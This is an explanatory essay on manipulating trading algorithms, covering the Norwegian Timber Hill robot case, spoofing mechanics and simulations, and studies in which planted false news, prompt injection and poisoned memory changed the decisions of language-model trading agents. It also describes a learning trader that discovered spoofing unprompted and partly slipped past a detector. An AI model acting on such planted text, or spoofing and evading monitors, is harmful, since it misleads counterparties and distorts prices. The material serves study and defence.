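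He also rejected the comparison with an incompetent human trader. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the constant losses and stop. The robot couldn't correct its own flaw, which would last until the people responsible for the robot discovered it. The two men could therefore carry on for months, creating false prices in the market each time. Tønder saw these repeated false prices as the central issue, not the faulty programming that made them possible.

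The two sides disagreed most sharply about harm to anyone besides Timber Hill. The experts thought that if the traders had bought every share on offer at the best price, others might have concluded that the share was too cheap. The traders' small purchases mostly left some shares unsold, so the majority held that they had sent no such signal. This is hard to reconcile with Webster's earlier finding that the same trades could mislead. She had pointed out that other traders could see that one broker was handling all the trades but not that one person was behind them, so only a trained observer would see through the pattern. Tønder thought the unsold shares did not excuse the traders. He added that the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives,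 whose value depends on share prices.

The DnB example weakens the majority's argument more than the unsold shares do. A false quote is fairly harmless if only the robot that posted it acts on it. It does more damage when other firms use the price as data, and the more programs use it, the harder it is to confine the attack's effects to the original victim. The majority found little harm in a case involving two small traders and three thinly traded shares, and that finding might not apply to a busier market.

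According to the report that AmCham reprinted, many people in Norway saw the traders as Robin Hood figures, partly because they felt that automated trading gave large firms an unfair advantage. Larsen said that "any rational investor" could have done the same. Some people asked whether Timber Hill had done anything wrong, and Kjøde said the exchange had received many inquiries about whether a firm has a duty of care when it lets a machine trade. The prosecutors chose not to charge Timber Hill, and Kjøde suggested that the exchange's own rules for members might apply instead.

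A month after the judgment, the prosecutor asked in a presentation whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot. Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*, pointed out that all five judges had found the trading fell within the ban, that the majority had been in doubt and that each new case would depend on its facts. He also noted that a new EU regulation was coming.

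### Would the EU Market Abuse Regulation change the result?

That regulation, usually called MAR, replaced the directive and now applies as Norwegian law. It would probably change the result for a trader who repeated the scheme, but mainly because of how the authorities enforce it. The definition has changed little for this kind of trading. MAR still bans transactions that give or are likely to give misleading signals, and those that secure or are likely to secure an artificial price. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, quotes an official Norwegian report on the introduction of MAR in its *Vedtak om ileggelse av overtredelsesgebyr* ("Decision to impose an administrative fine"). According to that report, the new definition largely continues the old one. Since all five judges thought that the trading met the old definition, the result under MAR depends on whether the unwritten exception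 would still protect the traders.

MAR has an exception for a trader who can show legitimate reasons and a market practice that the regulator, Finanstilsynet, has formally accepted. The old law had a similar exception, which didn't help Larsen and Veiby because the regulator had never approved what they did. The MAR exception wouldn't help them now either, because Norway has no accepted market practices under MAR, as Finanstilsynet stated in its *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* of 30 April 2026. That leaves the broader exception on which the majority relied. Tønder argued in 2012 that courts should apply it in light of the common European rules, and his argument is stronger now that the European text is itself Norwegian law.

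In recent Norwegian practice, the fact that trades were real has offered little protection against a finding of manipulation. Norway's finance ministry upheld a fine of NOK 100,000 against a man who had made 196 tiny purchases of shares in Hynion in 2023 (Finansdepartementet, 2025). He paid NOK 6,090 for the shares and more than that in brokerage fees, and many of the purchases raised the price by over 3%. The ministry concluded that he had no real interest in buying and that the purchases were therefore likely to mislead. A court could say the same of the ten-share purchases in the Timber Hill scheme. In April 2026, the financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, fined an investor NOK 500,000 for pushing up a share's opening price with purchases that he insisted were real. He has appealed, according to *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon*, a presentation by the regulator's staff (Beichmann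 and Skaane, 2026).

The regulator can also fine a person up to NOK 43 million for deliberate or negligent manipulation without a criminal trial. The ministry noted that the authorities must prove the manipulation on a clear balance of probability, and that such a fine counts as a punishment under the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the fine counts as a punishment, a trader could argue that an exception from criminal law should apply to it as well.

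Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a separate decision about trading up to October 2025, addresses the 2012 judgment. It concerns a man who placed orders he didn't intend to carry out in order to move other traders' orders, often those of algorithms (a form of spoofing, which the next section covers). The regulator decided that the acquittal didn't help his case. It pointed out that MAR had widened and clarified the definition of manipulation, and it didn't believe that the market generally accepted what he had done. But it also distinguished his case from the earlier one because Larsen and Veiby had made real trades, while he had placed and withdrawn orders. It therefore didn't need to decide whether their acquittal would still stand under MAR.

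## Spoofing: false orders and the algorithms that read them

Larsen and Veiby had to buy shares to raise Timber Hill's quotes, because the robot responded to trades. Many other programs also respond to unfilled orders, so a trader can influence them without buying anything. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. For example, a spoofer who wants to sell might place a large false buy order, wait for other traders to raise their bids, sell to them and cancel the false order. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe a variant called layering, in which the trader submits many orders on one side of the order book to move the price.

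### Predicting the next price

A simple way to predict the next price is to weight the best bid and the best ask by the number of shares waiting on the opposite side:

size-weighted price = (bid size × ask price + ask size × bid price) / (bid size + ask size)

If many people want to buy and few want to sell, the sellers will probably run out first and the price will rise, so a long queue of buyers raises the price estimate towards the ask. With bids for 500 shares at 10.00 and offers of 500 at 10.02, the estimate is 10.01. If somebody bids for another 4,500 shares at 10.00, the estimate rises to about 10.018 without a trade.

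The same information is often expressed as an imbalance, which is the bid size minus the ask size, divided by their sum. Here it rises from 0 to 0.82. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, point to many studies that use the imbalance to predict the next trade or price move.

Suppose a market maker bids 0.01 below the estimate and asks 0.01 above it, rounded to the nearest cent. The false order raises its quotes from 10.00 and 10.02 to 10.01 and 10.03. A spoofer can then sell 500 shares at 10.01 instead of 10.00, gaining 5.00, and cancel the false order. Cancelling it lowers the estimate again but doesn't reverse the sale. This injected data point stops affecting a program that reads only the current book as soon as the order is cancelled, but it may continue to affect one that also counts recent orders.

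The spoofer's main risk is that somebody fills the false order. The spoofer would then own 4,500 unwanted shares, and selling them 0.02 lower would lose 90, or 18 times the intended gain. The genuine buy orders for 500 shares at 10.00 were placed earlier and so fill first, but they offer little protection against a large seller.

Spoofers therefore usually place their orders further from the best price. This has no effect on a formula that reads only the best bid and ask, but many programs read several price levels. Suppose a program gives full weight to the best prices and half weight to the next level, and each of these four queues has 500 shares. A false bid for 4,500 shares at 9.99 raises the weighted bid size from 750 to 3,000, while the sell side stays at 750. The estimate rises from 10.01 to 10.016. The false order moves the estimate nearly as much as before, and it is much safer because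 a seller must first exhaust every bid at 10.00. Fabre and Challet describe an earlier model, fitted to market data, in which the weights did not fall steadily with distance, so a deeper order could have more influence than a nearer one.

### Sarao, the crash of 2010 and the US ban

On 6 May 2010, US share indices collapsed and quickly rebounded in the trillion-dollar Flash Crash. Nearly five years later, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British futures trader, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to the allegations summarised in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), Sarao used an algorithm before the crash to place orders worth about $200 million that seemed to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Frequent changes let a spoofer keep false orders close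 enough to the market to influence it but too far away to trade.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.8 million in gains. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

Sarao's part in the crash is disputed. The CFTC concluded that his manipulation was responsible for significant order imbalances. But a 2010 joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission had focused on a mutual fund's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures, and Wang and colleagues note that later analysis cast doubt on Sarao's causal role. Both accounts could be partly right, since a large sale does more damage when false sell orders have already discouraged buyers. His guilty plea doesn't settle the question, because spoofing is a crime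 whether or not it causes a crash.

The US Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which amended the Commodity Exchange Act, the law on futures trading. The law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ..." (quoted in Byrd 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*). This definition wouldn't cover the Timber Hill scheme, whose trades were real. Intent is also hard to prove, because honest traders cancel orders all the time, but a pattern of orders can help to show it. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example from a 2013 notice by the UK's financial regulator. A trader allegedly used large sell orders to buy at a low price, then immediately replaced them with large buy orders to sell at a higher price, all within 0.6 seconds.

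According to Byrd, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement. The more recent Norwegian decision discussed in the previous section applied the EU's Market Abuse Regulation to false orders placed as late as October 2025.

### A simulated market with traders who learn

Historical data rarely show who placed an order or why, so researchers often build artificial markets in which they know both. The market in Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017) has two kinds of trader, both of which receive a noisy estimate of what the share is worth. The "zero intelligence" traders pick a price at random around their own valuation and learn nothing from other traders' orders. The "heuristic belief learning" traders also use recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price will trade.

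A learning trader who considers buying at price P calculates

chance = (traded bids at or below P + asks at or below P) / (the same sum + rejected bids at or above P)

The trader assumes that a bid at P should succeed if a lower bid did, and fail if a higher bid did. For example, if the trader remembers 40 favourable orders and 10 rejected bids at P or higher, the estimated chance of success is 80%. A false buy order that counts as 30 more rejected bids lowers it to 50%, and the trader may bid higher as a result. An order counts as fully rejected only after a grace period. One cancelled halfway through that period counts as half a rejection, so quick cancellation weakens the false signal but doesn't remove it.

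The simulated spoofer kept a large buy order one tick (the smallest possible price step) below the best bid and moved it whenever the best bid changed. Wang and Wellman ran each combination of strategies 20,000 times. Without a spoofer, traders in most market settings did better by learning from the order book, and their learning made prices more accurate. Adding the spoofer raised prices when there were enough learning traders, and redistributed gains between learning traders and zero-intelligence traders. The false orders couldn't directly mislead the zero-intelligence traders, who ignored them.

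Wang and Wellman then let traders change strategy in response to the spoofing. Fewer chose to learn from the order book, but in most settings some still did, because honest orders remained informative. Spoofing generally reduced the traders' total gains. Ignoring the book would have protected traders completely, but they would have lost useful information.

Spoofing a learning trader is a short-lived form of poisoning, if the test for poisoning is lasting change. Each learning trader keeps a running table of successes and failures, much like a search engine's table of clicks. A false order changes that table and affects later bids until it drops out of the trader's memory, which covers a set number of recent trades. Wang and colleagues treat the whole market as a function that turns orders into a price, and on that view spoofing is a variant of evasion.

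The simulation makes spoofing easier than it is in real markets. Its spoofer reacts infinitely fast, so nobody fills the false order, and honest traders order only one share at a time. A real spoofer faces large sellers, delays, surveillance and the risk of prosecution.

### Who pays for the spoofer's profit?

Byrd's simulated market had 500 random traders, 500 value traders who compared the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. He first added a spoofer with hand-written rules that bought shares, placed false bids just below the best bid, and sold once other traders had raised the price. He later replaced it with a program that learned by trial and error which actions made the most money. The table gives average profit per trader per day, in dollars.

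| Trader | With an honest trader | With the hand-written spoofer | With the learner, false orders of 1,500 | With the learner, false orders of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The added trader | 517 | 88,985 | 120,997 | 61,764 |
| Order-book trader nearest the exchange | 1,985 | −15,494 | −101,012 | −214,718 |
| Each of the other nine order-book traders | −1,654 | −267,769 | −546,697 | −756,587 |
| Each value trader | −30 | 1,011 | 2,068 | 3,413 |
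| Each random trader | 55 | 3,661 | 7,732 | 10,510 |

The order-book traders together lost about $2.4 million a day to the hand-written spoofer's scheme, but the spoofer kept less than 4% of it. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who didn't read the book and could sell at the inflated prices. So spoofing can do far more damage than the spoofer's profit suggests, and a fine based on that profit alone would understate it. Larger false orders also kept increasing the damage after the learner's profit began to fall. Byrd suggests that the learner's occasional catastrophic losses came from false orders that somebody filled.

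The order-book traders in this market followed a strategy that false orders could exploit day after day. The spoofer's actions did not retrain them, so the attack was closer to evasion than to poisoning. Such large losses would be unlikely to last in a real market, since a firm losing a quarter of a million dollars a day would switch its program off.

The learner was not told to spoof, but it could place and cancel orders below the best bid, and it learned that doing so was profitable. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, and argues that conditions on the US exchange Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to manipulate the order book. Spoofing that an algorithm learns by itself is a problem for a law based on intent. Byrd points out that CFTC guidance excludes merely reckless trading from the ban, so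 a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might not break it.

Byrd also tried to prevent the behaviour by training a detector on examples of spoofing and steering the learner away from actions it flagged. The detector's average score fell from 0.755 to between 0.04 and 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the learner still earned about $20,000 a day. Byrd concludes that the learner made money without learning to spoof. But nine of the ten order-book traders still lost about $85,000 a day each, roughly 50 times their losses with the honest trader. The learner may have found ways to mislead them that the detector didn't recognise, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can't inhibit such behaviour.

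An attacker can also hurt a program without profiting. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulates a market maker that adjusts its quotes to the imbalance in the order book, and an attacker that places many small orders chosen to mislead a price predictor. The attacker lost money on average, and the market maker's median profit fell by 8%. Random orders of the same size reduced that profit by 5%, so most of the effect came from extra orders of any kind.

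### Attacks on trained price predictors

In simulated markets, other traders respond to a false order, but researchers have invented those traders. Historical data contain real orders, but these can't react to anything the attacker adds. For this reason, *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of compliance controls for automated traders, pairs a minimal order book, which doesn't reproduce the statistical patterns of real markets, with replays of real price paths.

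In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained three kinds of model on historical Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. The models read 60 seconds of the order book and predicted whether a measure of the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is a small margin, although Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable predictors typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

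Unlike the average described earlier, the one the models use weights each price by the number of shares at that price. Adding a bid for 4,500 more shares at 10.00 therefore lowers this average from 10.01 to about 10.002. The same false order can push two programs' inputs in opposite directions, so an attacker needs to know how each program uses the order book.

In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knew the model and the whole 60 seconds in advance, and calculated which extra orders would most increase the model's error. For one neural network trained on Ford data, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker needed about $24,000 on average to back the orders, which made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth over $2 million reduced accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

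Real attackers don't know the next minute's orders, so Goldblum and colleagues also designed fixed sequences of orders in advance and tested them on later data. A sequence built on the Ford network changed a correct prediction to the one the attacker wanted 36% of the time against that network and 40% against a different type of network that the attacker hadn't seen, but only 12% against a simple linear model. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the method rediscovered tactics that human spoofers use. One sequence placed orders alternately on opposite sides of the book, which caused a dip in the average and led the model to predict a recovery.

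These are evasion attacks, because the models had finished training and the false orders changed only their inputs. The tests measured only the models' predictions, so they don't show that a firm would have traded on them, that other traders would have left the false orders alone, or that the attacker would have made money.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues studied an attacker who either hacks a trader's data feed or is the dishonest broker supplying it. Their three models used 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes for large US companies to predict the direction of the price five minutes later, with 66% to 68% accuracy. The attacker prepared one small pattern of changes from 120 past samples and added it to data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or less than four cents on a $141 share.

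The altered data made the models predict a rise in over 92% of cases on average, although only half the samples were real rises. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A pattern built for one model worked about as well on the other two, probably because all three processed the data the same way before predicting.

This too is evasion, but an ordinary trader couldn't carry it out, because the attacker has to alter the victim's copy of the market data rather than place false orders that everyone sees. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing feeds from several brokers, which would expose altered data but not spoofing, because every broker would report the same false order.

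Neither attack changed what a model learned, so the results offer little evidence about poisoning. Nehemya and colleagues retrained a model on altered data, but as a defence, with the altered examples correctly labelled. When these examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to a little under 60%. A predictor that kept retraining on live orders might learn to give less weight to large orders that rarely trade. It might also learn a false pattern that the spoofer could use again.

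### Which order books are easiest to spoof?

A false order should have less influence in a book that already contains many honest ones. In the size-weighted example, 4,500 false shares raised the estimate by 0.008 when each side held 500 shares. With 50,000 on each side, they would raise it by only 0.0004.

Simulations support this. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020) found that a spoofer could profit once its false orders outnumbered the honest orders waiting in the book. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets, where traders can buy or sell a lot without moving the price far. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of the Korea Exchange, which used trading records that identified individual accounts and found that spoofers usually targeted volatile shares in companies with a low market value.

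Share price matters as well as trading volume. Goldblum and colleagues could barely impair their models of Nvidia, although its trading volume was only about a fifth of Ford's. An Nvidia share then cost about $180 and a Ford share about $9, so an attacker with the same budget could add far fewer Nvidia shares and had less control over the average.

An exchange can also make its order book harder to spoof by hiding part of it. Wang and colleagues tested a design that hides a set number of price levels nearest the best bid and ask, so a spoofer has to place misleading orders without seeing the prices around them. In their simulations, probing for the hidden prices took more effort and risk than the gains justified. The design also hides information from honest traders, so it improved the market only under some conditions.

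Fabre and Challet studied where in an order book a false order works best, using Bitcoin and Ether orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They trained a small neural network to predict how the mid-price would move over the next second. Its inputs were the spread and 30 measures of recent orders, which gave less weight to orders that were older or further from the best price. Even in the slowest-fading measures, an order's weight fell to 37% after a tenth of a second, so a false order would have to take effect almost immediately.

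The researchers then added hypothetical orders to the data to see how the predictions changed. Orders of at least $50,000 had the greatest effect when they were within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. Farther from that price, both the effect and the risk that somebody would fill the order decreased. The test used only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Bitcoin orders also affected Ether predictions much more clearly than Ether orders affected Bitcoin predictions. A spoofer could therefore place false orders in one market and trade in the other, which would be harder to detect.

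Fabre and Challet also applied the model to 88 million orders and reported that 31% of the large ones, those of at least $4,500, "could spoof the market". (They date this data to December 2024 but the training data to December 2022.) The figure estimates how many large orders could have been used for spoofing, not how many were false. An order counted if it would, on average, have reduced somebody's cost of selling $100 of Bitcoin. The saving could be as small as the exchange's fee of five cents, whereas the fee for reselling an unwanted $4,500 purchase would be $2.25. The rule therefore tends to count large orders that are unlikely to trade, but patient investors and market makers who quote at several prices also place such orders. The suspicious orders often came in bursts of similar round sizes, which suggests that one trader sent each burst, but the data don't identify traders.

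## False news and the trading programs that act on it

Spoofers mislead trading programs about supply and demand. Many trading programs also read the news, so anyone who can plant a false report may mislead them about events that move prices.

### The Associated Press tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a US news agency, and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Before the tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m., the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was up 1% on the day. According to the Press Herald, share prices fell immediately and kept falling for two minutes.

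The index dropped 0.9%, temporarily taking $136 billion off the value of its companies, as The Week reported. Investors who held their shares regained their losses, but someone who sold $1 million of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery would have lost about $9,000. The Dow Jones Industrial Average also fell 145 points and recovered about four minutes later, according to The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!*. Risk Management Magazine's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013) puts the whole incident at about ten minutes. The recovery was probably quick because the report was easy to check. AP announced within minutes that hackers had taken over its account, and the White House confirmed that the president was fine.

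The tweet was a single extreme, false data point that moved the whole market because people and programs trusted its source and, according to R&D World, Twitter users repeated it 4,000 times in under five minutes. A limit on extreme data points would help little here, because a true report of an explosion at the White House would look just as extreme.

It is unclear how much of the fall automated trading caused. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reported that a program searching trusted news sources for combinations of alarming words had set off the selling, and that a fairly small firm might have been running it. But regulators had not identified the firm or firms. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* describes the role of such programs as unclear and also blames human traders. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, the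 trading blogger Brown reported that the selling on his charts began about two minutes after the tweet. That delay would have given people time to react, but it conflicts with the Press Herald's account. Both explanations could be partly right, since a news-reading program may have sold first and other traders then followed the price down.

People in the market mostly blamed automated trading, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013), and the chairman of the CFTC said the episode showed the need to consider regulating such trading. A keyword program of the kind Rogow described doesn't learn from such an episode, so it would sell again on the next similar headline unless its programmers changed it.

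### Language models that trade on the news

Newer programs pass the news to a large language model, which can interpret whole sentences rather than search for keywords. A language-model trading agent also sends the model market data, then turns the model's answer into an order. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts. Interactive Brokers, the firm behind the Timber Hill robot, later did the same.

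In the October 2026 preprint *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested how easily false news changes a trading agent's decisions. They collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent was a short program that made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. For each decision, the model received recent prices, standard indicators calculated from them, the agent's holdings, some news and instructions to follow the price trend. It returned buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the agent and could only post text where its news feed would pick it up.

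Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's normal decision, then added a false item and counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. Fabricated information changed 62% of decisions on average. Prompt injection, which adds text containing new instructions for the agent, changed only 14%. A quarter of the prompt injection tests targeted tools that this agent didn't have, and without them the figure is 16%. When the researchers repeated 150 decisions without adding anything, none changed, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the results.

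The difference probably arises because the agent is instructed to trade on news. A false report is the kind of input it is meant to use, whereas an order to abandon its strategy conflicts with its instructions. False reports of concrete events worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about market sentiment worked worst, at 51%. Two short items about company executives changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions.

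These items depended heavily on looking credible. When Wang and Saxena removed the source or the urgent wording from one of them, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Wording that marked a report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility, not to evidence it could verify. However, they ran each wording only five times on a single stock, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Giving less weight to a report with no source is also sensible. The agent's weakness is that it can't check whether the source made the claim, which was also the problem in 2013.

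The agent took account of which company a report was about, and false news about one company changed its decision on another only 7% of the time. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed gave no protection. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false report, unlike AP's denial, which came within minutes.

The effect of an attack also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. False price indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy, presumably because the real indicators already supported buying. False events changed 69% of decisions to hold and 100% of decisions to buy. Each stock was in only one of these groups, so differences between the stocks may explain some of these results. No attack changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock, but this isn't evidence of resistance, because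 the agent was going to sell anyway.

### Larger models and teams of models

Wang and Saxena used five stocks to test five of the strongest attacks on larger OpenAI models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem before it answers. Newer models have since overtaken it. The table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| Model | False events | False sentiment | False indicators | Several false sources | All tests |
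|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected false indicators, which contradicted the real ones it had been given, but it had no data to check a false event against. Wang and Saxena conclude from the last column that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o. But in the other columns, GPT-5 resisted false events much better and did worse on false indicators. With only five stocks, neither difference is very reliable.

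In these tests, as in the main ones, the false item was labelled as adversarial, which made some models look safer than they were. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item in a separate test, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. Unlabelled items changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies.

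Adding more models helped only in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. The single agent changed 75% of its decisions on those stocks. The figure fell to 28% when one model analysed the news, a second assessed the risk and a third traded. It fell to 9% when three analysts worked separately and another model combined their reports for the trader. But it was 74% when the three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided. Wang and Saxena think the debate made the false story look like a consensus.

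The false story reached the trader's colleagues in every arrangement, so the protection came from the trader not acting on a hedged summary. Wang and Saxena didn't test whether the same team would act on a true report of a sudden event. A team that ignored all surprising news would resist false reports equally well, but it would be little use for trading on news.

### What a changed decision is worth

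Any changed decision counted as a success, but about 95% of the changes were to the action, such as from hold to sell, rather than to the quantity. In a further 990 runs that imitated real kinds of company and market news, 543 decisions changed, and 474 of those (48% of all these runs) changed to the action the attacker wanted.

The victims' losses were much less consistent. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the agent's own money and $10,000 of borrowed buying power. A single false item made almost no difference to the final balance. Daily false good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose strongly, while daily false bad news left the victim $309 worse off. The attacker could make the agent buy or sell a stock, but whether this lost money depended on how the market moved afterward.

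The replay also left out much of what would happen in a real market. The agent's orders had no effect on prices, and no rival traders bought when it sold too cheaply. The replay filled each order at the next day's opening price, by which time a company would often have denied a false report. An order placed this way during the AP hoax would have gone through long after the hoax was over.

It is also unclear how many real trading agents resemble Wang and Saxena's main agent. They chose a small model and a single call because news loses its value within seconds or minutes, and larger models are slower and cost more. That is reasonable for very fast trading, but their agent worked from daily prices, so it had time for a slower, better model.

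*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also measured returns under false news. It replayed one October of trading in about 100 large Nasdaq shares, with $5,000 in starting capital and no trading fees. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one followed a fixed sequence.

| Agent and news | Return over the month | Most held in one stock |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 39% |
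| Adaptive, real news | 11.59% | 80% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.26% | 77% |
| Procedural, false news | 5.83% | 19% |

False news cost the adaptive agent about $317 compared with real news. Some of that loss may have occurred because the fabricated stories replaced real ones for the chosen stocks, depriving the agent of useful information. The agent also put up to four-fifths of its money into one stock, so a few lucky or unlucky choices could account for much of the gap.

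Yan and colleagues' false-news test isn't good evidence that the fixed sequence protected the procedural agent. They describe the agent's return under false news as close to normal, but the test didn't include a run of that agent without false news. Its undisturbed runs elsewhere in the paper returned only 0.91% and 0.99%, about a sixth of its return under false news. A difference between the experiments is a more likely explanation for this gap than the false news itself.

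### Agents that remember what they read

None of these language models retrains on the news, so planting a false report is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Wang and Saxena's main agent also starts afresh with each decision, so a false report stops affecting its decisions once it leaves the agent's feed.

Other agents store news and past decisions, which they search before they trade. For example, such an agent might save a false report that a small company has overstated its sales. When it considers buying the company's shares a month later, its search returns the report, perhaps without the denial that followed. The false report then affects the model's behaviour, much as in poisoning, although the model itself is unchanged. A large store of accurate news may not help as it does with a running average, because the search selects items by relevance, and reports about other companies don't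 dilute the only report about this one.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with this kind of memory on 60 days of Bitcoin prices from March and April 2023. The researchers added false news every day and adjusted it based on which earlier items had changed the agent's decisions. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions changed. Its return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival methods of writing false news changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and the agent's return rose to between 40% and 53%, so here too changing a decision often did not cause a loss.

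The attacker in this experiment planted news and also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without the altered instructions, the attack still changed 14 decisions. Giving the agent a summary of recent price behaviour reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11.

Because the false news arrived daily, researchers can't use this experiment to separate the effects of stored and new items. A decision that changed on day 40 might have depended on that morning's news or on something the agent had saved weeks before. To measure the lasting effect, researchers would have to add one false item on one day, keep everything else the same, and compare the agent's later decisions with those of an agent that received no false news.

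Yan and colleagues found clearer lasting damage when they added invented trades to the files in which the agents recorded their holdings. The agents then repeatedly planned from a false account of what they owned. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%. This attack requires access to the operator's files, which someone who can only post a news story doesn't have. The 2025–2026 experiments therefore make lasting harm from a single false report plausible, but they haven't demonstrated it.

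### Would many agents make the same mistake at once?

A false headline that misleads one small account harms only that account's owner, but Wang and Saxena warn that thousands of agents could read the same feed through a few similar models and all trade the same way within seconds. They don't measure this effect. Their main evidence is that the same false items often changed the decisions of models from different companies.

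Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike the models are. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between the share's price and its fair value explained. If the remaining parts are independent, they largely cancel out across many traders. If they have an average correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of their average across N traders is

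(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as traders join. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for any number of them, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. A hundred independent models would reduce the variance to about 0.0002, but a hundred models this similar would reduce it only to 0.0101. Even a thousand of them would reduce it only about as much as two independent models would.

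*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an earlier review, cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

In Ross and colleagues' test, more capable models agreed more closely with each other, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, spreading accounts across models from several companies would give less protection than one might expect. But the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so the pairs were not independent and the trend is less certain than the statistics suggest.

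Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which orders did move the price. The share's fair value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model traders with good information kept the price closer to fair value than random traders did, and the more of them there were, the closer it stayed. Their similarity helped here because they all corrected the same error.

The effect reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. If every trader marks down a share worth 120 by 27.5%, its price will tend towards 87, and adding more traders who believe the same thing won't correct it.

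This experiment is better evidence of what happens when agents share a false belief than of how often they would share one. Each simulated market used copies of a single model, and every copy received the same comments, which included an instruction to trade on the lower value. The false comments continued for all 100 rounds, and nobody denied them, so this was a sustained, coordinated attack, unlike the single tweet of 2013. The markets also had no well-informed traders to buy the underpriced shares.

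Real agents would probably differ more. Wang and Saxena found that false news changed 70% of their agent's decisions when they set it to trade aggressively and 28% when they set it to trade conservatively. Its response also depended on the stock and on what it already planned to do. Agents with different settings, holdings and trading times would not all sell at once, but enough of them might sell together to move a price.

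The number of accounts that would have to act together depends on the share. Each successful false item in Wang and Saxena's replay led to about $16,000 of orders. At that size, about 256,000 accounts would have to sell together to match the $4.1 billion futures sale that US regulators examined after the 2010 crash, while 63 could match a full day's volume in a share with only $1 million of daily trading. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes crowded selling by similar agents as plausible in mechanism, and the evidence supports little more than that. Thinly traded shares would need the fewest agents, but are also likely to have the fewest monitoring them.

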